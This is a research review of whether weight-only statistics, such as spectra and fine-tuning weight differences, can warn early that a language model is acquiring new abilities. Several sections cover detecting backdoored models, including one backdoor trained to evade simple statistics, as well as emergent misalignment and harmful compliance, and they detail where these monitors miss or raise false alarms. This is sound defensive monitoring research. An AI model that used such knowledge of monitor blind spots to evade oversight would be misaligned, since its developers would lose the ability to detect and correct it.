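A larger model also learns more things, and their effects on the weights overlap. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle, some much more common than others. In each version, the network had to tell whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each version dropped suddenly, but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

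Their model gives a rough idea of how crowded training could become. It assumes that the kth most common skill is useful for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α), and that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to that share. (This α is unrelated to the exponent fitted to spectra.) Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083 from the way Pythia's loss falls with model size. The table adds an assumption of its own, that each skill forms during the last tenth of the time it takes to learn:

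| Skills already learned | Skills forming at the same time | Tokens for which the newest skill is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 40 million |

The exact numbers mean little, but the trend makes monitoring harder, because as training continues, more skills form at once and each affects fewer predictions. A model shaped like Llama 3 405B has 882 large matrices, so 1,000 skills would average more than one per matrix even if each changed only one matrix. A statistic computed from a whole matrix could then change as smoothly as the average loss, even though every skill in it formed suddenly.

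*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured this smoothing with 64 similar puzzles. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical puzzle. The model generally learned more frequent puzzles earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. When a puzzle combined two parts, its loss could fall in two steps, one for each part.

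Results on real text are less clear-cut than on these puzzles. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of just one. They took this as a sign that most predictions depend on several skills.

How much the skills overlap in time is still disputed. According to the theory in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, which would make crowding worse. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that Michaud and colleagues' model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes a "domino model", in which learning of each skill starts when another is complete, and this seems closer to published results. If large models learned that way, there would be little crowding, but the paper doesn't claim that the domino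 model fully describes them.

Language models seem to learn abilities in a fairly regular order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying emerged first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The order had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, but it was consistent only when emergence was defined as reaching a fixed accuracy. The study used about 20 checkpoints per model, so if every task emerged, four or five would emerge between consecutive checkpoints on average. A change in the weights over that interval could come from learning any of those tasks, or one of the many abilities that nobody was testing.

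### From toy tasks to ordinary text

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) tested whether an early signal from toy tasks also works in language models. The signal, RankMe, measures how many dimensions a model's activations effectively use on examples of one task. It needs inputs because it applies the effective-rank formula to activations instead of weights.

Billa trained models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters on eight tasks at once, from copying to multiplication. RankMe counted as leading if its changes correlated most strongly with later changes in behaviour. On the four hard tasks, which took thousands of steps to learn, RankMe led in every case in the two smallest models and in 75% of cases in the next two. In the smallest model, the median lead across all eight tasks was about 700 steps.

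The 75% for the fourth model, which has 25 million parameters, is doubtful. It implies that RankMe led on three of the four hard tasks, and therefore on at least 37.5% of all eight tasks, but Billa gives the overall rate as 25%. RankMe was also poor at predicting which ability would come next. When two tasks emerged in a different order in models of different sizes, it predicted the change correctly only 26% of the time.

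RankMe's lead over behaviour did not carry over reliably to Pythia. It changed after behaviour did in the 160-million-parameter model and gave mixed results at 410 million. At 2.8 billion, Billa examined 17 checkpoints around step 65,000, where arithmetic is known to improve suddenly, and found no distinctive change for arithmetic.

The broad pattern did carry over. RankMe collapsed early in training, then partly recovered, and the largest model was in a later phase of compression. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) had already found these three phases in Pythia and OLMo 2 models, and they looked much the same regardless of the text used to measure them. Researchers can use the phases to estimate roughly how far training has progressed, but not to tell which ability is forming.

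Billa attributes the missing lead partly to the way a language model develops many abilities at once from overlapping text. The test questions are another possible cause. The toy models' questions came from the training distribution, but for Pythia, Billa wrote separate sets of only 16 to 200 examples. Better questions might recover some of the lead.

These results make a weight-only signal seem less likely, but they don't test for one. RankMe has the advantage of using examples that single out one task, while a weight spectrum mixes the effects of everything the model has learned. If RankMe loses its lead on ordinary text despite that advantage, a spectrum will probably do poorly too. Weights could still change before activations do, so only a direct test could settle the question.

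### The largest direct test

Pythia-410m appears to be the largest model in which anyone has tested whether a weight-only signal comes before a particular ability, and Li found no lead there. Xu calculated weight statistics for larger models, with about a billion active parameters, but did not establish a lead. The studies of 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter models describe spectra but don't test whether they give early warning of an ability.

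Llama 3 405B is about a thousand times the size of Pythia-410m. Researchers could study part of that range without training a new model, because the checkpoints that Liu and colleagues used are public and include a model with 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues already know when each of their tasks emerged in that model, so researchers would only need to compute the weight statistics and check whether any changed before the tasks emerged.

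## Are changes made by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to see?

After pretraining on general text, developers train a language model further to make it more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many abilities of current models come from these later stages. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, simple rules check each answer. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this method a key driver of progress on complex mathematics and programming.

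A weight-only monitor has an advantage here that it lacks in pretraining, because there is already a finished base model to compare with. Subtracting the base model's weights from a later checkpoint removes everything that training has left alone. Suppose that training adds one weak connection, of strength 0.1, to a matrix:

```
                   base          after training        difference
                   [ 10  0 ]     [ 10    0 ]           [ 0    0 ]
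                   [  0  1 ]     [ 0.1   1 ]           [ 0.1  0 ]

singular values    10 and 1      10.0005 and 0.99995   0.1 and 0
```

The spectrum of the full matrix hardly moves, but the new connection is all that remains in the difference.

Real differences also contain noise, so a new pattern still has to pass the random-matrix threshold. *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) shows that whether it does depends on how concentrated the change is. Suppose a change to a square matrix has 16 times the squared strength that a single direction needs to stand out. If training spreads the change evenly, outliers appear only when it covers fewer than 16 directions. Gupta suggests that this could separate fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave from harmless fine-tuning that moves the weights equally far, if the harmless kind is more spread out, which nobody had measured.

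Many experiments can't answer that question because they use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the base model and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to each chosen matrix. The developer fixes the adapter's maximum rank in advance, so a concentrated change may reflect only that choice.

### Finding new behaviours in the difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' weights to find directions associated with new behaviours. They compute this difference for the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer. They then keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer without using any data.

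Monitoring along those directions does need data. While the model handles ordinary requests, the method measures the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values. It then flags any input whose similarity falls outside the recorded range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this mainly on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Here, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They also checked whether the method flagged questions about subjects that developers had trained models to forget.

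| Type of fine-tuning | Share detected | False alarms on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor through LoRA, a fifth type | 67% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor through training all weights, three types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor through reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Forgetting a subject, three models | 36–95% | 0.74–1.79% |

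The triggers in the 67% case included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary requests, so the recorded range probably already covered them. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

Subtracting the base model's weights made a large difference. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the full weights instead, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

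The method also needs a lot of ordinary traffic before its false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be low. An input raises an alarm only if it is the most extreme so far along some direction, so the rate is at most about 2t/n for t directions and n inputs. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

To find out what the directions mean, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 then summarised the conversations that matched each direction most and least strongly. Mathematics appeared in the summaries of 5.3% of Llama's directions but only 1.5% of OLMo's. This fits the models' mathematical abilities, since OLMo solved 8.5% of a set of school-level problems and a closely related Llama model solved 80.6%. Political content made up about 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning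 data but matched none of its directions, so the leading directions don't simply reflect what was in the data.

These results are good evidence that the difference contains useful information about new behaviours. But the alarms flag inputs to a finished model, not checkpoints. A developer could compute the same directions throughout fine-tuning, though this study doesn't show whether they would appear before the behaviour does.

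### Does an adapter turn before the model misbehaves?

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to testing the timing. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced this with a single rank-1 adapter, small enough to track as a pair of vectors. It reported that the adapter's direction changes sharply around when the broad misbehaviour appears.

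Researchers measure how sharply the adapter turns at a given step by taking the cosine similarity between two displacements, from its position at that step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The similarity is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line, 0 if it makes a right-angled turn and +1 if it reverses. The calculation uses only weights, but the result for each step isn't available until five steps later.

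Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. The rank-1 adapter turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but not in the later phases. At other times its path wavered, whether the model's behaviour was improving or worsening. They found no correlation between the turn and the misbehaviour, which they say rose as soon as the model trained on risky advice. If so, the turn came after the misbehaviour began.

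This evidence against the signal is weaker than it looks. Rao and colleagues compare the turn with misbehaviour scores that appear to come from a different run, which used larger adapters of rank 32. The missing turn in the third phase also may not be a missed warning. In their first experiments, the model stayed well behaved when training returned to risky advice. They later found that this was because the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the misbehaviour came back. If the adapter measurements come from the first experiments, there was little misbehaviour in the third phase to warn about.

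It is therefore still unclear whether the turn comes before, with or after the behaviour. Finding out would require testing behaviour frequently in the same runs as the adapter measurements, and repeating those runs with several random seeds.

A monitor that uses activations has had stronger results on this problem. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven activation directions related to alignment. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. Harmless fine-tuning could also move the activations a long way, so the size of the movement alone was not a reliable sign of danger, but the pattern across all seven directions still separated harmless from dangerous fine-tuning. However,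 the researchers chose these directions because they already knew what kind of change to look for.

### Reinforcement learning and the main directions

Reinforcement learning seems to change the full spectrum much less than supervised fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36–92% unchanged. For one 14-billion-parameter base model, the figures were 18.8% and 68.3%.

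Rounding explains part of this. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, so stored values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate in the researchers' own runs was 0.000001, and each update moves a weight by roughly that much, so a weight near 0.02 would have to move in the same direction for about 60 updates before its stored value changed. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights did change. A monitor should therefore use the optimizer's higher-precision copy of the weights, where there is one.

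Zhu and colleagues also measured how far each matrix's strongest singular directions had rotated and how much its singular values had changed. After reinforcement learning, the directions had rotated only slightly in every layer, and the singular values were almost identical to the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. In the 14-billion-parameter comparison, the two methods had reached similar mathematical performance, so the smaller change after reinforcement learning didn't mean that the model had learned less. The directions and singular values were also stable in models trained as agents for web research, software engineering and other tasks, and in two models trained on human preferences.

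Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of each step. Reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before the step, which limits how far the weights, and therefore the singular values, can move. They also argue that the pretrained model's structure steers updates away from its strongest directions.

This is a problem for a monitor that watches the full spectrum. It agrees with Borodin and colleagues' finding that a model kept its gains in mathematics after they restored its old singular values. But the difference could still contain a clear signal. In the two-by-two example, the full spectrum also stayed almost the same while the difference contained a single strong direction. Other researchers have found that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at rank 1, which suggests that a few directions can be enough to capture what the model learns.

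Even a clear signal might not show which ability a model is learning. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. When they scrambled the internal arrangement of some layers in another model without changing what it computes, the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance. Where the weights change therefore depends partly on the base model, not only on what it is learning.

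### Strong directions and actual abilities

Preference tuning shows a few directions growing within a single run. It trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, tracked the adapters of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a maximum rank of 64:

| Spectrum of the adapter | Step 31 | Step 837 |
|---|---|---|
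| Largest singular value | 0.0014 | 0.0170 |
| Second largest | 0.0012 | 0.0069 |
| Third largest | 0.0007 | 0.0059 |
| Median effective rank | 43.6 | 42.0 |

An adapter normally starts at zero, so its growth alone shows only that training has continued. The ratio of the first value to the second is more informative, and it rose from about 1.2 to 2.5. The effective rank hardly changed, so a monitor that relied on it would have detected almost nothing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, in 12 settings that included preference tuning and reinforcement learning, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

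They then tested what the strong directions do. They split each finished adapter into its 16 strongest directions and the rest, and loaded each part into the base model separately. They did this for two runs, one trained mostly on tasks with short, direct solutions and the other on tasks that need several steps. On tasks like those in training, accuracy was:

| Part of the adapter loaded | Direct tasks | Multi-step tasks |
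|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Whole adapter | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 16 strongest directions | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| All other directions | 15.7% | 15.9% |

The strongest directions changed the model's behaviour most, but applying them without the rest of the adapter almost destroyed the ability that the whole adapter had improved. They did better on trick questions in the multi-step run, with 45.4% accuracy compared with 46.0% for the whole adapter and 32.9% for the base model. A strong direction in the weight difference is a sign that behaviour has changed, but not necessarily that the model has gained an ability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested behaviour only at the end of training, so we can't tell from the growth between steps 31 and 837 whether the spectrum gave early warning.

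*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether spectra can show what a model was trained to do. The study trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some with preference tuning that rewarded harmful answers and others with preference tuning that rewarded unhelpful ones. A simple classifier that used singular values and directions separated these two groups perfectly, although the test set held only five adapters. The size of the adapters alone did not help separate the groups.

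The classifier also separated both groups from healthy adapters. But Paul had made the healthy ones with supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have recognised the training method instead of the harm. A further test makes this more likely. Paul made some adapters by inserting activation directions into the weights. These adapters left the model unable to write coherent text, yet the classifier rated every one of them healthier than every preference-tuned adapter.

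Among the other adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. In the group that Paul trained towards harmful answers, both the score and compliance rose as the number of training steps increased from 50 to 2,000. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate regardless of which rises first, so these results don't show that the score rose before compliance did.

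### Turning weights into descriptions

A description of what changed would be more useful than an unlabelled direction. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a separate adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which gave the model a favourite topic that it mentioned only after a secret code. They used 4,660 for training and the other 100 for testing.

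On Qwen3-4B, the answers to "What topic were you trained on?" scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. Guessing the topic from the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The method still worked when the secret code was an invisible character that did not appear in its training. But it failed to report the code itself in all 100 test cases for each of five models.

The method also had to learn each kind of change separately. When fine-tuning had taught the model a news story, a describer trained on topics scored 1.25, while one trained on news scored 4.22. A developer looking for an unknown ability would not know which examples to train on. The method also runs the changed model, so it isn't strictly weight-only, but nobody has to guess the topic or the trigger first.

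In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a separate language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read weights directly. It receives a model's full weights instead of a weight difference and answers questions such as whether one pathway dominates. The models it reads have only one layer and about 2,000 weights. Its training set had about 4,400 of these models, many with harmless oddities such as dead neurons or enlarged matrices, but none with a backdoor.

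Kabra and colleagues then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On the standard type of backdoor it reached 0.93, and at a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean models. In a second test with four types of backdoor, it scored 0.81 overall. They compared it with a simple statistic based on the size and singular values of the value and output matrices:

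| Type of backdoor | Weight Oracle | Simple statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start of the input | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to evade simple statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, but much weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the end of the input | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The simple statistic did slightly better than the trained reader on the mechanism it was designed for, but it was no better than chance on two of the others, where the trained reader did much better. The trained reader's main limitation is the size of model it can handle. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in all the weights would take too much computation for models with more than a few million parameters.

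General-purpose models can also read some weights without special training. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a plain-text copy of every weight in image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude inferred from stored statistics that some networks had stopped training after about three updates. It also found that one network's output layer treated vehicles and animals differently.

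Claude's account of what the networks had learned was much less reliable. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude still found the two groups but gave them the wrong names. It described one network as recognising animals, though that network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined correct local arithmetic with memories of well-known datasets.

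Ahmed also summarises a report on GPT-6 Astra by Takehi and colleagues, which is more positive about small networks. GPT-6 Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play, although the prompt labelled what each input meant. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (too ready to agree with the user). It succeeded only when it was also given their attention patterns, which are obtained by running the models on text.

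## How should such an alarm be tested, and what must it beat?

Most evidence of early warning comes from finished training runs, where researchers already knew what the model had learned and when. In a fair test, the developer settles on an alarm first, then trains new models and counts how often the alarm was right. Howe tested forecasts of induction this way, after working out the scoring rules on networks that grok.

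### What counts as a good warning

Under Howe's rules, an alarm can go off only once in each run, and its lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the ability's emergence. An alarm after emergence scores nothing, and a run in which the ability emerges without any alarm counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of runs without emergence in which the alarm goes off. Howe chose thresholds on one group of runs, keeping this rate at or below 5%, and measured lead times on another. Without such a limit, a long lead time means little, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run never misses and has the longest possible lead time.

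Dating emergence also requires a fixed threshold. Howe at first used the point where a run reached half its own highest score, but one extreme reading late in a Pythia run made that date wrong.

Many studies report only how well a signal separates one group from another, usually as an AUROC, which ignores when the signal appears. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using alarms for language models that get stuck repeating themselves while writing an answer. A stuck answer always runs to the length limit, so a rule that checked only whether an answer had reached the limit had an almost perfect AUROC. But that rule could never give a warning, because by then the model had finished repeating itself. The paper instead fixes the false-alarm rate in advance and compares each monitor with random alarms that go off equally often.

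The same comparison is useful for training runs. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, trained small transformers on modular addition and recorded how much probability they gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed examples. Their signal is the error of a simple linear model fitted to that record over a short window, which tends to rise around the time a network generalises. The AUROC was about 0.93, but the alarms themselves were much less impressive:

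| Alarm rule | Warned in grokking runs | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reaches 5 times its baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error reaches 10 times its baseline twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error reaches 20 times its baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |
| Random alarms (calculated) | About a third | Half | About 1,900 steps |

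The last row assumes a random alarm that is equally likely to go off at every step and does so in half of all 6,000-step runs. Networks of this kind generalised at around step 3,400, and the random alarm would go off before then in about a third of runs. The rule in the second row gave a warning more often than the random alarm, but with a shorter lead. With only five grokking runs, even the higher detection rate is uncertain, and the same rule detected none of the grokking runs in a second group of seeds.

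### Forecasting induction in thirty runs

Howe's 30 transformers learned an artificial language in which some sequences contained repeated passages. Induction counted as having emerged when repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats, a factor of about 7.4 in probability, in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10.

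The previous-token head alarm and the best loss threshold ranked the runs equally well (a correlation of 0.977), but the alarm's median lead was 975 steps and the threshold's was 50. The alarm's lead ranged from 825 to 1,125 steps, while the loss threshold went off 25 steps too late in at least one run. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good. The models' copying also improved slightly before the sudden jump, but the timing of the two was unrelated (correlation −0.03).

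Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by measuring the usual gap between alarm and emergence in 15 of the runs. The resulting rule, that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, was right for all 15 remaining runs. Howe then kept the rule unchanged and trained models in two new settings. It was right for all 10 wider models trained on text with less repetition, and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

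The frozen rule still depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe found a steadier pattern across 80 runs, with the alarm coming at about 84% of the time to emergence. A new rule predicted emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right for five new runs at an untested learning rate.

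That rule is much less precise than the first. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the rule forecasts emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That range is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 1,750 for the emergence times of all 30 original runs. The new rule is useful mainly when a developer has changed the settings and has no earlier runs to compare with.

### Runs that cannot learn the ability

If a model lacks an ability only because training stopped too early, an alarm may have been right. To count false alarms, Howe therefore trained models that could not acquire induction however long they ran. Ten saw the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one attention layer.

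None of these 15 runs had a false alarm, but the ten without repetition were an easy test. Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in them anyway. None did, because the current token was enough to predict the next one. The highest previous-token scores in those ten runs were only 0.036 to 0.061.

Howe therefore made the artificial language described earlier, which rewards looking one token back. In this harder language, the alarm went off falsely in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe then required a previous-token head and an early improvement in copying to appear in the same test, because either sign could mislead by itself. The early improvement alone gave brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the blocked runs of either language. In the ten runs that did learn induction in the harder language, the combined alarms came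 in exactly the same order as induction emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The repair relies on knowing how induction works and on testing the model's behaviour. A weight-only alarm would have neither advantage. The blocked runs used to test it should also be as hard as Howe's second set, so they should include everything else that can change a spectrum, such as changes in the learning rate, batch size and data mix. An alarm that stays silent only while those settings are constant would probably go off repeatedly in a real run.

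### Two signals that failed

The simplest weight-only statistic is the total weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Howe tested it on small networks that grok on handwritten digits. It gave early warning in ordinary runs, but its median lead time fell to zero when Howe altered training to hold the norm at a different level. These networks could still generalise, so the norm had tracked the timing of generalisation well only under the usual settings.

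*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Howe trained 30 one-layer transformers on modular addition with an extra objective that rewarded them for representing sums with the same answer in similar ways, and 22 of them generalised. Howe then trained 15 networks without the extra objective, rescaling their weights so that each one's total norm exactly matched that of a network with the objective at every step. None of the 15 generalised. In one case, a network that generalised after 9,800 passes through the data had the same norm throughout training as one that never generalised, so no alarm based on the norm could have told them apart.

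Wang, Ying and Kanamori also tested the norm. It separated grokking runs from others with an AUROC of 0.98, but gave no alarms on new seeds, even with a threshold loose enough to allow false alarms in half of the runs used to set it. Weight decay, which directly affects the norm, varied between runs, so the norm may mostly have reflected the training settings.

The second failure, a "label-free" spectral probe, was at first Howe's most impressive result. It appeared to warn of grokking 34,200 steps in advance, and it passed an initial validation. When Howe tested it on new runs, under criteria fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms in networks that had settled on a solution that could not generalise. It had largely been detecting which runs Howe had modified rather than which were about to generalise.

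This failure would be strong evidence against weight-only monitoring if the probe had used only weights, but Howe doesn't specify whether it did. "Label-free" means the probe didn't use the correct answers, but it could still have used inputs. Howe's other study doesn't clarify this, because it includes both a measurement that needs only the weights (how far a few frequencies dominate the number embeddings) and one that needs inputs (how the network groups 1,024 test examples). Either way, the failure is a good reason to confirm an alarm on new runs, including blocked ones, before trusting a long lead.

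### How many false alarms to expect

Altogether, Howe's correctly combined alarm had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If an alarm stays silent in n independent blocked runs, the highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

```
highest plausible rate  =  1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Blocked runs without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
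|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Howe's results are therefore compatible with false alarms in up to about one run in 11. This figure depends on treating the 33 runs as equivalent, although they come from different languages and two ways of blocking induction. The harder language alone has only ten blocked runs, so its limit is 26%. Both figures also depend on future runs resembling the tested ones, which is doubtful for a frontier model.

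A monitor that watches every matrix has a further problem, because it performs so many tests in a single run. Suppose that it checks the 882 large matrices of a model shaped like Llama 3 405B at 500 checkpoints, and that each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm:

```
882 matrices × 500 checkpoints × 0.001  =  441 false alarms
```

Correlation between the tests doesn't change this average, but it changes how the false alarms are distributed. If all the tests are independent, nearly every run has between 380 and 500 false alarms, spread over 59% of its checkpoints. If all the matrices always move together, each checkpoint has either 882 false alarms or none. About 61% of runs then have no false alarms, and most of the rest have them at only one checkpoint. Real training lies between these extremes, since a change in the learning rate affects every matrix while other fluctuations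 affect only a few. Neighbouring checkpoints are also similar, so false alarms would tend to continue over many consecutive checkpoints.

A stricter threshold for each test can keep the chance of any false alarm in the run below 5%. Without assuming anything about how the tests are correlated, the error rate per test would have to be about one in nine million, which is too rare to measure directly from a few training runs.

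A simpler solution is to set one threshold for the whole run. The developer computes the statistic for every matrix and checkpoint in a blocked run, records only the highest value, and repeats this for other blocked runs. If the alarm threshold is the highest value from 19 blocked runs, a new run of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. This method accounts for correlation because each blocked run contains the same correlations as the run being monitored. But a threshold high enough to exclude every fluctuation in 19 runs may also exclude the early growth of a real mechanism.

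### Monitors that use a few inputs

A weight-only alarm also has to compete with methods that run the model on a small set of examples. Besides Howe's precursor, these include Xu's measure of how much each attention head's outputs vary, and Hennick and Corlouer's measure of how the losses on different examples vary together. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) computed the local learning coefficient for individual heads.

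| Signal | What it needs | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor head and early copying | Repeated sequences and knowledge of the mechanism | Median of 1,900 steps in the harder language |
| Variety of a head's outputs | 2,000 artificial sequences | One or two checkpoints for induction heads, none for previous-token heads |
| Covariance of losses | Repeated loss measurements on chosen examples | Not scored |
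| Local learning coefficient of a head | Training data and many altered copies of the weights at each checkpoint | Not scored |

The precursor also appears before induction in public language models, though these models show only roughly how long before. Howe examined five Pythia models and two from the OLMo families. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but no induction. Induction had appeared by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens. All five Pythia models acquired induction at the same checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens, so they cannot show whether the precursor predicts differences in timing between runs.

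Xu's measure requires less knowledge of the mechanism but is also less specific. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, its longest lead times, two to four checkpoints, were for heads that ended up attending mainly to the first token of a text. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, the four heads that learned to recall a code word stood out at around step 800, just as the model learned the task. Xu describes the measure as a general indicator of specialised computation and uses a separate test of attention patterns to determine what each head does.

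Hennick and Corlouer's indicator is meant to detect groups of examples whose losses start to rise and fall together. It is the variance of the eigenvalues of the losses' covariance matrix. If the losses on two examples are independent and each have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are both 1 and the indicator is 0. If their correlation rises to 0.9, the eigenvalues become 1.9 and 0.1, and the indicator rises to 0.81. The indicator reacted to transitions in four settings, but Howe points out that the study gives no lead times or false-alarm rates and doesn't compare the indicator with simpler rules. The indicator can detect an ability only if some of the chosen examples depend on that ability.

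The local learning coefficient takes the most computation of the four. To estimate it for one head, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues repeatedly make small random changes to that head's weights and measure how much the loss increases. In a two-layer transformer, heads with the same function had similar coefficient curves over training, so the coefficient contains information about the function a head is developing. But the researchers grouped the heads by their complete curves, which are available only after training. The estimate also assumes that the loss is at a local minimum, which is unlikely partway through a run. The researchers trust the ranking of heads more than the values.

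These methods also have difficulties outside small models. Billa found that an activation signal lost its lead on ordinary text. None of the methods has been shown to work on an unknown ability in a large model, so the standard for a weight-only alarm is not very high there. The standard is much higher for induction, because a developer can get a specific warning by running the model on a few artificial sequences.

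### When the ability has no name

A weight-only alarm adds little when researchers know the mechanism behind an ability, because they can usually write a small test that takes little computation and shows whether the ability or its precursor is forming. The alarm would be most useful when they don't know the mechanism and so cannot write that test, but then they also cannot interpret a change in the weights.

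An alarm can be useful without identifying the new ability. A developer who can't run a full set of evaluations at every checkpoint could use the alarm to decide when to run them. The evaluations would then identify the ability, if they cover it. The weight spectra take little computation, so the alarm should be judged mainly on whether it leads to better-timed evaluations than a fixed schedule.

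Suppose a developer evaluates the model at ten evenly spaced points and can run ten more evaluations. If a new ability is equally likely to emerge at any time, the original schedule finds it after an average delay of 5% of the run. Adding the extra evaluations to make twenty evenly spaced points reduces the average delay to 2.5%. Saving them for when an alarm goes off reduces the delay further if prompt alarms catch more than half of new abilities and false alarms don't use up the ten evaluations first. With 882 independent tests per checkpoint and the one-in-a-thousand error rate, false alarms alone would require evaluations at about 293 of the 500 checkpoints.

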